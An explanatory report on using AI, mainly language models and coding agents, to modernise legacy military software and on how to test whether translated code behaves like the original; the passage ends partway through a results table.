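# Using AI to modernise legacy military systems: benefits, risks and oversight

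## What is a legacy military system, and why upgrade it with AI instead of replacing it?

A legacy military system is equipment or software that armed forces still use even though its design, parts or programming language is out of date and costly to maintain. Examples include payment programs, supply databases, and aircraft, ships, missiles and vehicles, which commonly serve for decades. Armed forces have always patched and refitted these systems. They now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to rewrite old software and advise the people who maintain old machines, and in some cases they build AI into the machines themselves.

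### A mainframe and a fighter

For its report *Information Technology* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, asked 24 agencies which computer systems they most needed to modernise. It scored the 69 systems they named on age, support, security and cost. One of the 11 worst belongs to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025). GAO withheld the system's name and calls it System 3. Two Pentagon agencies use it to manage and pay contracts with arms suppliers, and it has 13,322 users.

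System 3 dates from 1964. Its programmers wrote it in COBOL, an early language for business records, and in assembly language, which spells out a processor's instructions one by one. Most of that design is still in use, but it runs on a mainframe, a large central computer, whose oldest hardware is two years old, under warranty and supported by its maker. The average member of the system's team is over 60, and officials told GAO that COBOL and assembly programmers are hard to find and slow to train on the system.

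The broader meaning of "legacy" is more useful than the Pentagon's own definition, which covers systems due to retire within three years. System 3 has no firm retirement date, so it might not qualify under that definition.

Fighter aircraft age differently, because mechanics can inspect and repair an airframe for decades, but the electronics inside it fall behind within a few years. The most important of these electronics here is the mission computer, which combines sensors, displays and weapons. Engineers call its software the operational flight program. Air forces therefore often keep the aircraft and change the computer, as the US Air Force is doing with the F-16.

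Changing the software alone can be slow too. On many older aircraft, the code that keeps the plane flying safely is mixed with the code for radar and weapons, so changing one can mean checking everything again. General John Lamontagne, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, said in June 2026 that older aircraft can sometimes go 18 months between updates, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Eyes Faster Software Updates for More Aircraft*. That figure describes the bad cases, not the average. He wants to separate the two kinds of code so that engineers can update a radar without taking the aircraft out of operations.

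An opponent can adapt in much less than eighteen months. *Compiling Advantage*, a Hudson Institute policy memo by Lord and Patt, gives the example of the Excalibur guided artillery shell in Ukraine. Its initial efficiency rate of 70 per cent fell to 6 per cent in six weeks, after Russian forces adjusted their electronic warfare. Fighters differ from shells, but they also depend on signals that an enemy can jam.

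### Age and upkeep

The 11 systems GAO rated worst were between 23 and 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. Across the 24 agencies, operations and maintenance made up about 79 per cent of planned computer spending for fiscal 2025, or $83 billion. The share of that for legacy systems is unknown because the White House budget office does not ask agencies to report it.

Britain's military inventory systems have the same problem. Each military command runs its own core system, and two of them were nearly 40 years old in about 2023, according to *Defence inventory management* by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor. Computer Weekly's *Ancient MoD IT systems could cause supply issues for frontline troops* identifies these two as the Army's and the Navy's. The Ministry of Defence has a £2.5 billion programme to upgrade its supply computers and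 standardise how the services use them.

Upkeep, which includes parts, maintenance, support contracts and personnel, makes up about 70 per cent of a weapon's lifetime cost, according to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2026). The Pentagon reviewed 36 weapon systems in fiscal 2023 and 2024 and found "critical" cost growth in 14 of them, meaning that the upkeep estimate had risen at least 25 per cent above the latest independent estimate or at least 50 per cent above the original one. An earlier review found growth of 179 per cent since 2012 for the Navy's F/A-18E/F Super Hornet fighter.

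In 12 of the 14 cases, the military services gave longer use as one of the causes. The planned life of the Navy's MH-60S helicopter, for example, rose from 30 years to 50.

These figures do not show how much more an ageing machine costs from one year to the next. When the Navy adds 20 years to a helicopter's life, the estimated cost of the rest of that life rises even if the cost per year stays the same. Eleven of the 14 programmes had also bought more units than planned, and 11 had left costs out of earlier estimates. The series will not continue in this form because Congress dropped the reporting requirement in December 2025.

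### Why old systems stay in service

Replacements are often late. The Pentagon announced in March 2000 that System 3 would retire in October 2002, but missed the date because newer technology could not handle the system's complex functions. It wrote another plan in 2015 but never funded it. The Minuteman III nuclear missile also remains on duty while its successor is behind schedule.

A funding shortfall explains part of the delay. In Shephard Media's *UK watchdog reveals $22 billion hole in military equipment plan*, the National Audit Office put the cost of Britain's ten-year plan at £305.5 billion, against a budget of £288.6 billion. That finding is now several years old, and a newer one has to wait for the successor plan, which the ministry had still not published in May 2026, according to the National Audit Office's *Affordability of the MoD's Investment Plan* (2026).

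Knowledge of how these systems work also disappears. John Hale, chief of cloud services at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, said in 2024 that some mainframe programs remain critical to daily operations although "the people who wrote those are dead" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon using AI to modernize legacy code*, 2024). Where the documents are missing too, the code may be the only full record of what the system does. This matters because old government programs can contain decades of laws and regulations, and a new version has to apply them consistently enough to stand up in court, according to *Legacy IT Modernization with AI* by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government.

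Old programs are also connected to other systems. MOCAS, a COBOL mainframe system that the Pentagon uses to manage contracts, handled about 334,000 of them through 50 connections to other financial and contracting systems, according to Defense One's *DOD names 7 to $142M deal for modernizing contract system* (2016). Anyone who replaces such a system has to keep all those connections working.

The problem with old hardware is getting parts. In May 2025, Army officials said they had just issued the last available camera of the old type for a remotely operated gun mount and would fit a redesigned one from then on. In MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), the chief information officer of the Pentagon's supply agency said some weapon parts take two to five years to buy, make and deliver.

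Before software can run on a Pentagon network, an official must also grant an "authority to operate", a decision that the risk is acceptable. Lord and Patt write that these reviews can take months or even years, and that one office often does not accept another's approval, so the wait is repeated for each system. Budget rules add further delay. When a Pentagon accounting system needed a single software patch, managers and lawyers had to work out which parts of it were improvement and which were upkeep, because the two come from different funds.

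### Three ways AI enters

AI can write the upgrade, usually with a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text and code that can explain, write and translate programs. Engineers give it the old code, and it drafts a version in a modern language. In November 2026 the US Missile Defense Agency was asking companies for such tools to convert weapon software from Ada, C and older C++ without changing its logic or timing, according to ExecutiveGov's *MDA Seeks AI Tools to Modernize Legacy Missile Defense Code*. The Pentagon is also trying out automated translation on System 3, but GAO does not specify whether those tools use AI, and programs that translate code by fixed rules are much older than LLMs.

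The finished product in this case may contain no AI at all. The model is used only during development, and the software installed on the ship or mainframe is ordinary code that people can read and test like any other. Its risks are those of faulty software, such as a rounding error, a lost rule, or a reply that comes a fraction of a second late. Following this logic, Pentagon rules in force since September 2026 require AI-written code to pass the same or similar review as handwritten code, and require human approval for AI changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

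AI can also advise the people who maintain equipment. A program uses repair records, sensor readings or stock levels to predict which part will fail or run short, and a person decides whether to act. The supply agency whose parts take two to five years to obtain hopes to spot shortages early enough to order in time. The Army also plans a computer model of its industrial base for a similar purpose, according to Federal News Network's *Army's Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (2026). This use of AI does not change the aircraft or vehicle itself. If the prediction is wrong, mechanics may discard a good part or leave a worn one in place, and the outcome depends a good deal on how readily they trust the program.

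The third possibility is AI inside the upgraded equipment. For example, an army might add software to an old tank's thermal sight to pick out vehicles in the picture. This software is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data, in this case thousands of images, rather than from rules written by hand. In the field, the tank may operate in conditions that the training images did not cover, and an inspector cannot tell from reading the code how the software will behave there.

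That makes it harder to give assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system is safe, secure and does what it should. Translated code can be tested against the old program, but there is no such standard for a learned component that does something new. A single project can combine the approaches, though each part would still need its own kind of evidence. For example, an LLM might help move an aircraft's software to a new computer, which might then have room for a learned component.

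### Upgrade or replace

The argument for upgrading old systems starts from the poor record of new ones. *DISA Taps Red Canyon Technologies to Set Up Computing Modernization PMO* (Bennet, 2026) quotes a DISA director who prefers reworking old code to starting afresh with "costly greenfield development". He runs the organisation behind the agency's AI code-rewriting initiative, so he is not neutral, but audits give him some support. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) reports that 14 of the Pentagon's 24 major business computing programmes had reported changes in cost or schedule since January 2023, and 12 of those reported cost increases. Several were a year or more late, according to GAO's *DOD Efforts to Buy and Maintain IT Systems Are Billions Over Budget* (2025). These figures are imperfect evidence about new systems because the programmes also include work on existing ones.

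Replacing an old fighter with a new one does not avoid late software and heavy upkeep. The F-35's mission capable rate, the share of time an aircraft can fly at least one of its missions, fell from 67 to 44 per cent between fiscal 2021 and 2025, according to Janes (2026). Defense News' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that Air Force officials blamed part of the latest fall in readiness on new jets that could not perform their missions because of software delays, along with scarce parts and corrosion. GAO estimates the lifetime upkeep of the American F-35s at $1.6 trillion. In Britain, two missiles that the F-35B needed by December 2024 will probably not be ready until the early 2030s, according to European Security & Defence. These problems do not prove that an older fighter would do better.

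The argument for replacement is that an upgrade prolongs the use of a system that should be retired. A faithful translation of a 1964 program reproduces the original way of working, including steps that exist only because of the limits of computers at the time. A cheap rewrite may also reduce the pressure to replace the system. The US Navy's Operation Cattle Drive favours replacement and aims to shut down old systems and duplicate databases instead of adding new technology on top. According to MeriTalk's *Navy, Army Leaders Push Business System Modernization to Boost Readiness* (2026), the acting under secretary of the Navy, William Mahan, admitted that results so far "have been mixed".

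A more encouraging example is the Army, which is retiring 33 business systems and merging another 12. A senior official told Federal News Network that this would save close to $100 million in fiscal 2026. The Army began the clean-up to give AI access to its data, so in this case AI was a reason to retire old systems. Savings forecasts like this one deserve suspicion, though. GAO found in 2023 that projects under a federal modernisation fund had so far saved $14.8 million of the roughly $756 million they were expected to save.

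System 3 shows that savings may have little to do with the choice. The upgrade would cost $60–90 million and save between $870,000 and $2.6 million a year, so it would take between 23 years and more than a century to pay for itself. The better reasons to upgrade are that the people who can repair the system are close to retirement, and that it has security weaknesses no one can fix without modernising it.

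AI can help modernise old code, but even better models won't solve shortages of spare parts or remove the need for officials to approve changes. Hale said that AI gets DISA's old code "80-85 percent of the way there" and that people finish the rest. His figure is an impression rather than a measurement, and the remainder may well be the hardest part. After experiments with LLMs on old government code, MITRE advised in May 2025 that agencies use them only under close supervision. Models have improved a lot since then, so this advice may be stricter than current tools require.

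Even a finished software update can go unused. The Army wrote one for its remotely operated gun mounts that warns soldiers who switch on the power before releasing the travel locks, a mistake that can damage the mount. GAO estimates that the update would save more than $130 million over about 30 years. The Army planned to release it in February 2023 but did not do so until August 2024. By July 2025, installation had been reported for fewer than half of the mounts, and officials suggested that there may have been too few people to load the software and too little money to post the discs. AI might have helped the Army release the update sooner, but it would not have sped up installation.

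The objection to upgrading is therefore strongest for duplicate databases and office systems, which can be shut down because another program can already do their job. It is much weaker for a weapon whose successor is years away, because the realistic alternative is to keep using the old weapon as it is.

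## How does AI rewrite old military software?

Rewriting an old program with a large language model involves more than translating the code. Engineers first have to find out what code they have and what it does. After translation, they have to compile the new version, test it, repair it and run it alongside the old one. Most of the published measurements come from banks and other companies, because military programmes have made many announcements but published few results.

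### From inventory to switch-over

The work starts with an inventory of programs, data files and connections to other systems. Some programs do not need translating. The US Air Force retired a COBOL payment system after five decades by moving its work to another accounting system, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center. MITRE's *IT Modernization Pipeline and Roundtrip Code Conversion* describes a process in which code that must be kept goes into a secure environment with private copies of commercial models.

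Engineers then cut the code into pieces, because a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is limited. MITRE's software works out the grammatical structure of a program first, so that the cuts fall between routines. *Leveraging LLMs for Legacy Code Modernization* (Diggs, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) describes a MITRE experiment in which each subroutine started as its own piece. The researchers merged the smallest pieces with their neighbours as long as the result fitted into half the window, leaving the other half for the model's answer.

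Context windows have grown since that experiment, where the smallest held 8,000 tokens, or fragments of words. Some models now take a million. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Using Generative AI to Help Modernize Legacy Software* reports that the Forge, a US Navy software factory, has programs of 7 million to 15 million lines, so engineers still have to split them.

Next, the model describes what each piece of code does, using comments, diagrams or written requirements. People can check this description before any new code is written, and the model can use it as a guide when translating. According to *Reversa* (2026), Macke and Doyle found that incorrect documentation can harm a model's understanding of code, while missing documentation does not necessarily do so. It may therefore be safer to leave a gap than to present a guess as fact. *Reversa* proposes tying every recovered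 statement to the code behind it.

The model then writes each piece in the new language. A compiler, the program that turns source code into a form a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the language's rules or calls a function that does not exist. Code that compiles is then tested, and the model or a programmer fixes any failures. Before switching to the new version, engineers run it and the old one on the same inputs and compare the results, although they can try only a sample of the possible inputs.

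Teams can do all this one piece at a time while the rest of the old system keeps running. Programmers call this the strangler fig pattern, after a plant that grows around a tree and slowly takes its place. Ana Kreiensieck, who leads software modernisation in the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer, said the department had "seen success" with it.

### When 999 plus 1 is not 1,000

A translated program can compile and read well but still give a different answer from the original. COBOL programmers declare how many digits each number may have, and `PIC 999` creates a three-digit field. Suppose a supply program stores its batch number in such a field and increases it with the line `ADD 1 TO BATCH-NO`. When the field holds 999, the sum is 1,000, which does not fit.

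If the programmer attached an `ON SIZE ERROR` clause, the field stays at 999 and the program follows the instructions in the clause. Without that clause, many compilers drop the leading digit and store 000. The behaviour can vary between compilers and their settings, so a translation team has to look it up for the compiler in use or test it by running the line.

A model asked to rewrite the program in Java will naturally write `batchNo = batchNo + 1`. An ordinary Java integer can hold values above two billion, so when `batchNo` is 999, the result is 1,000. If the old program's compiler drops the fourth digit, the two programs still agree for the other 999 of the 1,000 possible starting values, so a test with a randomly chosen batch number will almost certainly pass.

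If the Java version lets the batch number run past 999, a routine that opens a new register whenever the number returns to 000 will never open another. If the program writes the number into a record with three spaces reserved for it, the fourth digit may push everything after it one place to the right. A faithful translation would be `batchNo = (batchNo + 1) % 1000`, which keeps only the remainder after division by 1,000. That line looks odd to a Java programmer who has not seen the COBOL, so somebody may later simplify it.

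The code alone also doesn't show whether the return to 000 was intended. It may be a rule of the supply system, or a fault that nobody noticed because the count never got that high. Someone who knows the work has to decide.

### What coding agents add

A language model given a single prompt returns code that a person then has to test. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can open and edit files, run the compiler, read the error messages and try again. Studies of civilian code give some idea of how much this helps.

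Two of them concern PL/SQL, a language for programs that run inside a database. A large Dutch financial institution has about 2.5 million lines of it, without consistent documentation or automated tests, and wants to move to Java. In *Leveraging LLMs for Automated Translation of Legacy Code*, Solovyeva, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) tested AI translation on ten files of 43 to 83 lines each. They scored each translation by multiplying the share of the generated code that could stay unchanged by the share of tests it passed. With the best of five models and well-chosen examples in the prompt, the scores ranged from 0 to 87 per cent and averaged 50. Results from ten short files show that the method can work, but not how well it would work on the whole system.

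*LegacyTranslate* (Moti, Soudani and van der Kogel, 2026) used 68 longer samples from what appears to be the same system. When a model was asked for a translation without further help, none of the results compiled, because the new Java system relies on in-house libraries that the model had no information about. With three similar, already translated samples added to each prompt, 45.6 per cent of the results compiled and 30.9 per cent passed their tests. Further stages looked up the right library functions and fed errors back to the model, which raised the figures to 52.9 and 33.8 per cent.

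Most of the improvement therefore came from good examples, and the repair loop added little. This may be partly because the model was small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Engineers first had to translate code by hand to create the examples, and they also wrote the tests.

Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) tested a stronger agent on a larger job in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*. They used Anthropic's Claude Code to move 12 features of a business system for shopping malls from Visual Basic 6 to C#. The engineer who maintains the system first listed 331 business rules and database operations in the old code. The agent then worked from one standard prompt for each feature, with no human help until it had finished.

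It reproduced 70 per cent of the items on the list. The rate was 92 per cent for simple features, 81 per cent for medium ones and 47 per cent for complex ones. A second engineer, who had not taken part in the migration, checked the 160 business rules and agreed with the first on 93 per cent of them.

Of the 100 items that the agent failed to carry over, the researchers classed 94 as missing and six as badly written. In one feature, the old program saved a purchase request and emailed the people who had to approve it, but the new program saved the request without sending the emails.

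A repair loop cannot easily fix missing functions. It uses compiler errors and failed tests to find faulty code, but a missing function produces no error unless somebody has written a test for it. A reviewer who reads only the new program will probably not notice the omission either. The agent had all the relevant old files, so a bigger context window would not have solved the problem.

The agent also did better with rules written as explicit checks in the code than with rules hidden in settings, optional parameters or input-form events. COBOL's dropped digit is one such hidden rule. *LegacyTranslate* and the shopping-mall study both suggest that the useful human work comes early, when engineers write down the rules and collect the examples.

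The study made the agent's task harder than it would be in a real project, where engineers could send work back for correction. Alves and colleagues cite earlier research in which such rounds of correction significantly improved how closely the new program matched the old one.

### Speed and cost

In the shopping-mall project, the agent's work on all 12 features took 59 minutes of machine time and cost $50.29 in model fees. The complex features cost about $10 each. These figures exclude the engineer's work cataloguing the old code, running both versions, comparing their databases and inspecting every rule, as well as the work of finishing the missing 30 per cent.

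Manual conversion can be expensive. Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent five years and about $750 million moving its platform from COBOL to Java, according to a source that Solovyeva and colleagues cite. That project was far larger than converting 12 features, so the two sums do not show how much AI saves. However, they suggest that model fees will be small compared with the cost of people who know the old system and can check the new one.

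Kalohia (2026), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I*, reports that reading and analysing 3.4 million lines of old code went about 3.2 to 3.3 times faster with AI. The code came from an internal collection and Kalohia designed the method, so an independent test might give a lower figure. Faster analysis does not mean the whole project finishes three times sooner, because testing and approval still follow.

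### Can anyone check the model's explanations?

If written explanations guide the translation, someone has to know whether they are correct. Diggs and colleagues tested this on samples of code in two old languages, totalling more than 18,000 lines. The first sample was a 78-file module from the Veterans Health Administration's patient records system, written in MUMPS, a language developed in the 1960s for medical records. The second was 12 files of open-source software from Walmart, written in IBM mainframe assembly language.

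The researchers tested Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and Mixtral, all of which are now old models. When asked for comments, the models often rewrote the code as well, so the researchers replaced each human comment with a labelled placeholder and asked the models only for text to replace the placeholders. Four specialists in MUMPS and five in mainframe code then scored the human and machine comments for accuracy, completeness, readability and usefulness.

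The models' comments on MUMPS code were good. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 9.1 out of 10 for truth, and all four models' comments were more readable than the original programmers', though only Claude 3 Sonnet scored above 7 for usefulness. On assembly code, no model scored above 7 on anything except readability. Even the human comments scored only 7.31 for truth, compared with 6.53 for Llama 3.

Specialists are scarce and slow, so the researchers also looked for an automatic score that could replace them. They tried measures of how complicated the code was, how easy the comment was to read, and how closely it resembled the human comment. None correlated strongly with expert opinion. The best, a measure of similarity in meaning, had a correlation of 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

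This finding is more convincing for MUMPS than for assembly. The MUMPS specialists agreed with one another fairly well, with reliability between 0.65 and 0.89 out of 1, yet the best automatic score reached only 0.34. The assembly specialists barely agreed (0.12 to 0.22), so it is hard to see how any automatic score could have matched them.

Scores based on resemblance need a human comment for comparison, but most old COBOL programs lack adequate comments, as *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) points out. These scores therefore cannot be used where a model's explanation would be most valuable.

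It may be better to check explanations against the old program itself. *LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Thiyagarajan M, 2026) extracts claims about behaviour from a model's documentation and runs the original COBOL to test them. In the example above, a claim that the batch number goes from 999 to 1,000 would fail this test. The method requires an old program that still runs, which rules out some of the worst cases.

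MITRE has also had models check their own work. The models answer multiple-choice questions about the code to find "hotspots" where translation is likely to go wrong, and they sort their own translation errors into types. MITRE says this speeds up the search for common errors and shows promise for rare ones, but it gives no error rates. A model that misreads a line while translating may well misread it again when answering a question about it.

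### What military programmes have shown

The US Air Force's Bot Operations Team set out to turn programs in COBOL and IDEAL, another mainframe language, into working Java. According to Stanley, in *Air Force Business and Enterprise Systems Directorate Advances Code Modernization with AI*, the technical and functional baseline had been lost, meaning that no reliable record remained of how the code worked or what it was for. The team, which included a contractor, used AI to reconstruct that record and then built coding agents to rewrite the code.

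Stanley, the team's chief technology officer, credits its success to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini and to the people who worked on the project. He also says that Java translated from COBOL "can often be incoherent" at first. The success is self-reported, and he gives no line counts, test results, hours or costs. The article's claim of "potentially saving billions" refers to other programs that the Air Force might translate in future.

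DISA's ReForged office is at an earlier stage. Bennet reports that in June 2026 the agency gave Red Canyon Technologies an initial $3.6 million order to help set up the office, under a contract that allows up to $99.6 million in orders. That ceiling doesn't indicate how much the work might save.

Red Canyon's sales brochure for ReForged, *Modernizing Mission Systems for Operational Readiness*, advertises fixed prices and low-risk modernisation in phases. One of the contractor's tools combines language models with test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code. This is a sensible way to address missing functions, provided that the tests cover them. The brochure also promises "Proven Legacy Modernization" but gives no figures for code translated or tests passed.

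DISA has announced a related project called Fangorn, a cloud platform meant to replace old mainframes. It awarded the prototype to World Wide Technology in May 2025 (DISA, 2025). The award shows little beyond the agency's willingness to pay for an attempt.

The Missile Defense Agency is still asking for ideas. Its request of November 2026 seeks tools to translate Ada, C and older C++ into modern C++ or memory-safe languages such as Rust, which prevent common memory errors. The agency wants AI agents that can plan the work, translate, test and correct their own errors in a loop, and automatically generated tests to show that the new code "operates identically to the legacy baseline" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, 2026). TRACTOR, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, also targets Rust.

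That is a much higher standard than any of the civilian studies met. Companies have until 17 December to send their first papers, and the agency has set no budget, according to ExecutiveGov. The request describes what the agency would like to buy and is not evidence that anyone can supply it.

The Air Force had its base supply system converted to Java with automated tools that predate language models. The system began in 1965 in assembly language and had moved to COBOL before the Java conversion, according to *Lifting and shifting the Air Force retail supply system*. BES Playbook's *Automated Transformation (Code Conversion) and Refactoring of a USAF Mainframe Application* calls the project a success and reports that the system has nearly 20,000 users in more than 250 places.

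The supplier, TSRI, first builds a complete description of the old system in an intermediate language, then generates the new code from it. TSRI's *Automated Refactoring of a U.S. Department of Defense Mainframe to AWS* describes what seems to be the same system, which had 1.3 million lines of COBOL and cost more than $30 million a year to run before the move. The programme had a 25-month schedule. These figures come from TSRI, but the system is real, and no public military result from language models has yet matched its scale.

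Diggs and colleagues note that, with the older method, engineers can spend years on the basic tools for reading a rare language, and that converters with formal guarantees of correctness usually fit only narrow cases. Language models are attractive because they can start on an unfamiliar language straight away. Their advantage is less obvious for a common language such as COBOL, which already has good converters.

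### Secret code, scarce hardware and rare languages

Much military code cannot leave a classified network, so the AI model has to run on that network rather than receive the code over the internet. The Missile Defense Agency expects routine work at the Secret level and some tasks above it, and it must approve any foreign nationals on a contractor's team. Office software can raise the same difficulty. The Pentagon's finance service wants to convert 879,354 lines of COBOL in a system that must handle classified transactions, according to a contract notice on Govly.

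Classified networks may also lack the computers that large models need. Jason Hunter of the Forge told Air & Space Forces Magazine that limited hardware had been a struggle, and that his team would try several models over the following year. Smaller models can perform much worse. The main model in *LegacyTranslate* had 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. When the researchers tried a version half that size, none of its translations compiled.

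Rare languages add to the difficulty, because models learn a programming language largely from public examples, and there is far less public mainframe assembly than Java. MITRE's specialists scored the assembly comments well below the MUMPS ones, and Diggs and colleagues suspect this is because MUMPS is structured more like a modern language. Extra training on old code can help, and *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) describes a commercial mainframe tool that uses models adjusted in this way. But realistic old code is seldom public, and the armed forces cannot publish classified programs.

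The civilian success rates may overstate how well AI would rewrite weapons software. None of the studies tested Ada, and none checked whether the new program responded as quickly as the old one. An extra tenth of a second is acceptable when a shopping-mall system saves a meter reading, but it may be too long for software that tracks a missile.

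## How can anyone show that the new code behaves like the old?

Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same outputs for every permitted input. A real-time system has to respond before a deadline, so the new program must also meet the old one's timing limits. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach (2026), who manages DARPA's TRACTOR programme, says producing evidence of equivalence is "harder still" than translation. He needs that evidence to persuade engineers to give up code that already works.

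### What counts as the same behaviour

The most obvious obstacle is the number of possible inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion of them, and a computer testing a billion per second would need 585 years to try them all. Many programs also store data from earlier inputs, so the order of inputs can affect the output too.

Equivalence is harder to judge when the old code is in C, because the C standard leaves the results of some operations undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. The compiled program may then do anything. Wallach gives the example of a short C program that greets the user by a name taken from the command line. If nobody supplies a name, the standard does not define what happens, and the program may crash. A literal translation into Rust may also crash, while a hand-written Rust version prints an empty name. It is not obvious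 which version is equivalent to the original.

Researchers differ on whether Rust translated from C must match the original where the C has undefined behaviour. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) ignores differences that appear only in those cases, because the C standard permits any result there. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) treats the compiled C program as the reference, so the Rust should do whatever the C does when built with a particular compiler. However, the benchmark's automatic scoring currently excludes known cases of undefined behaviour.

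The compiled program is a suitable reference for a system already in service, because the equipment around it has been adapted to the installed program's behaviour. But the new program may then have to preserve some of the faults that prompted the move away from C.

Number formats cause problems that are harder to notice. COBOL's fixed-width fields can turn 999 plus 1 into 000, as in the batch-number example above. C and Rust differ in smaller ways. For instance, C's usual routines for reading a whole number accept " 12" with a leading space, but Rust's standard routine rejects it. A translation that looks faithful could therefore fail on an old data file that pads its numbers with spaces.

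Other systems may depend on a bug in the old code. Suppose a missile has always reported its altitude ten metres too high, and the ground station subtracts ten to compensate. If the translated code fixes the missile's error, the ground station will still subtract ten and show an altitude ten metres too low. Hassnain found a library in which the Rust version correctly handled something the C version got wrong, and counted the difference as a defect.

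### Tests, and tests of the tests

The simplest method is to replay recorded cases. Engineers save the old program's inputs and answers, then check that the new program gives the same answers. This shows that the programs agree on those cases, but recordings from routine use may contain few emergencies.

The expected answers can also be wrong. *Agentic C to Rust translation* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) found errors in 13 of the 100 test suites in a public benchmark whose tests people had adapted from C by hand. A report that all tests passed may also mean very little. In *ORBIT*, Farrukh, Palit and colleagues (2026) gave C programs to a coding agent without extra guidance. Its translations compiled and passed their tests, but they covered only 64.4 per cent of the functions and 3 per cent of the test cases.

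Differential testing goes further by running both programs on newly generated inputs and comparing the results. The old program supplies the expected answers, so a computer can run thousands of cases unattended.

A random input generator may never produce an input that the old and new programs handle differently. The Syzygy paper reported that a compression program translated from C to Rust passed a million random inputs of 10 to 10 million characters. When Hassnain gave both programs an empty input, the C program correctly wrote a closing block, but the Rust program wrote nothing.

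AI can help write these tests. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes an experiment at Intel in which Claude Mythos Preview wrote equivalence tests for 68 small C libraries. On average, the tests covered 88 per cent of branches (the alternative paths a program can take) and cost about $13 per library. However, a test can run a branch without detecting an error in it.

Engineers can measure how well a set of tests detects bugs by planting some, a technique called mutation testing. They take a translation that agrees with the original, change a "less than" to "less than or equal" or a plus to a minus, and run the tests again. After several hundred such changes, they know what share the tests catch. A clean result is fairly reassuring if the tests catch 90 per cent of planted bugs, but not if they catch 20 per cent.

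Planting bugs shows how well the tests catch errors, so it gives only indirect evidence about the translation. Some planted bugs don't change what the program does, so even perfect tests would miss them. Real translation errors may also be harder to find than a planted bug such as a swapped symbol.

### Proof with a solver

A mathematical proof can cover every input. Engineers turn both programs into formulas and use a solver, such as Microsoft's Z3, to search for an input that makes the outputs differ. They can use any input it finds as a test case. If the solver proves that none exists, the formulas are equivalent.

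*IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) applies this to COBOL programs translated into Python. In one example, a simplified tax program charges 24 per cent on incomes up to and including $191,950 and 32 per cent on higher incomes. Blain wrote a faulty Python version that uses "less than" where the COBOL has "less than or equal". Tests at $30,000, $75,000 and $150,000 all pass. Z3 finds that the programs differ at an income of exactly $191,950, on which the COBOL program charges $46,068 and the Python program $61,424.

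Ironproof uses fixed rules to write its Python, but it can also check code written by a language model. Blain ran it on 2,345 COBOL programs. Ironproof could express at least one output as a formula in 782 of them, and it proved 606 of those equivalent to the Python. Among programs that Blain had not written, it proved equivalence for 153 of 291, or 53 per cent.

Only 14 of these proofs cover a range of inputs that affects a proved result. Of the 606 programs, 540 take no input and can run in only one way, so running the old and new versions once each would have shown whether they behave the same. Another 37 read input that Ironproof does not model.

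Blain also compared an earlier version of Ironproof with a real COBOL system. Of 49 programs that had a proof and could run from start to finish, 24 gave a different answer from the Python on at least one variable that the proof covered. The main cause was the same as in the batch-number example. Ironproof's formulas, unlike COBOL, allow numbers of any length, so a valid proof can turn 999 plus 1 into 1,000 on both sides, whatever the real COBOL stores.

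In 13 of the 49 cases, the formulas matched the COBOL, but the finished Python file called an empty function when it ran, so the proof applied to code that a user would never execute.

Blain has a financial interest in Ironproof, so these unflattering results are more believable. Better formulas for fixed-width numbers should fix the first problem. Loops, files and databases will be harder to handle, and Ironproof could not fully model any of the 75 programs in two public collections of business software.

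The solver can still be a useful filter. In April 2026 Blain had Claude Opus 4.7 translate 94 COBOL programs from outside sources. Z3 found differences in 30 of the translations and could not check another 24. Blain measured these errors against the same imperfect model of COBOL, so the exact rate is uncertain, but each one came with an input that an engineer could try.

### Re-testing eleven translators

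Most developers of AI translators measure success with their own checks. In November 2026 Hassnain published an independent re-test, which began with a survey of 34 C-to-Rust translators that use language models and have a reported success rate from an automated check. Only one team had tested its check on translations known to be wrong. In 25 of the systems, the model repairs its translation using the results of running it on test inputs, and only six of these had results for inputs not already used in the repair.

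Hassnain re-tested the code of all eleven teams that had released both the original C and their own Rust in a form others could run. Fixed scripts generated the inputs, including the largest and smallest numbers, powers of two and their neighbours, pairs of command-line options, and empty or binary files. Hassnain then compared every output of the C and Rust programs.

A difference between the C and the Rust counted only if the C was well-defined on that input. The C code had to pass automatic checks for undefined behaviour under two compilers and give the same result at three levels of optimisation. Hassnain traced each difference to its cause in the Rust and counted each cause as one defect.

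All eleven teams had released defective translations. Tests of nearly 1,000 translations found 160 defects in 126 of them. Of the defects, 93 were wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs, and 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. In most of the rest, the Rust code followed a bug fix or a recorded answer instead of the original C code.

The last column of this table gives the share of planted bugs that Hassnain's own tests caught. A dash marks a missing figure.

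| System | Translations tested | Defective | Defective but accepted by the system's own check | Planted bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 | at least 78% (single numbers), 60% (arrays) |
| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 0 | 88% |
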